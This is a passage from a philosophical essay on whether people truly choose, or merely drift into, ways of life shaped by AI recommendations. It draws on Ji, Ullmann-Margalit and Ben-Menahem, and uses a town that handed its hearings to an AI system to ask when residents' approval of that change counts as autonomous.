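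Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, applies the distinction to AI. A system ranks some possible careers, say, and a student applies for the one at the top. She has plenty of options and nobody forces her, so she seems to have opted. But the ranking has already settled what counts as realistic or sensible, and she may never have considered what sort of life she was choosing. Ji calls this the illusion of opting. AI can lead people to convert or drift while everything still looks like choice. (Ji describes conversion as coercive. Ullmann-Margalit's convert only feels compelled, which doesn't require anyone to compel her.)

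Ji notes that someone may drift into a satisfying life or opt for a painful one. The distinction between drifting and opting concerns how people enter a way of life, not how good it is. It leaves open whether someone can make a life her own after drifting into it.

In ordinary cases, it seems that a person can make a preference her own even if she drifted into it. A woman helps in her uncle's bakery one summer, stays on because he is short of staff, and ten years later is running it. Then an old friend offers her the kind of job she once trained for. She thinks about how she ended up baking bread, compares the two lives, and turns the job down. In Mele's terms, she now possesses her attachment to the bakery autonomously, although she didn't develop it autonomously.

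Ullmann-Margalit's own argument suggests a difficulty, since the baker compares the two lives using values she got from ten years of baking. *Changing one's mind* (Ben-Menahem, 2020) explains that Ullmann-Margalit thinks people can't justify their most basic commitments with reasons, because all their reasons come from within some framework of commitments. She calls opting "a gamble on one's future self". If she is right, a person's later approval of a change may show only that the change was complete.

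Ben-Menahem replies that people's beliefs and values are more like a scientific theory, which people revise when it leads to results they can't accept, than a system of geometry, in which everything follows from axioms that nobody can question from inside. This revision can begin without any push from outside, as when Einstein began to overturn classical mechanics by thinking about a puzzle that had been in it since Newton. So someone who has drifted into a new outlook can still find fault with it.

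This reply is convincing, but it requires that people see the bad results and recognise them as bad. Ben-Menahem grants that calling a result bad is itself a value judgment. If a system wrongly refuses a family a home and nobody hears about it, Rosa's new outlook will not be tested. If she hears about it but notices only that the appeal was slow, her outlook will pass the test too easily.

The baker also had somewhere else to go. A preference about influence is unusual because people need influence to get influence back. Suppose it takes 40 points of influence to force the council to restore its old hearings. The residents could have done it when they had 50. Now they have 20, and nothing will change whether they approve of the arrangement or not. Their approval may be sincere, but it comes when refusing would be useless, just as the fox decided that the grapes were sour when he couldn't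 reach them. Kulveit and colleagues warn that a society could reach such a point before recognising that anything was wrong.

Approval therefore counts for more if people give it while they can still reverse the change. Ji proposes that institutions keep records of the assumptions behind an AI system's recommendations, let people revisit decisions, and help them recover options that earlier advice closed off. Ji is thinking mainly of decisions in areas such as careers and medical care, but a town could do something similar.

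Suppose Rosa's town brought back its hearings for a year, with residents making the decisions, and then voted on whether to keep them. The year would remind Anton of what he gave up. It would give Lena her first chance to compare her life with an alternative, although it might also change what she wants, just as the years before it did. If both then voted to hand the decisions back to the system, knowing how they had first come to accept it, it would be hard to say that they had merely drifted into that choice. But the town could hold such a trial only if the council agreed to be bound by the vote and someone still knew how to run a hearing.
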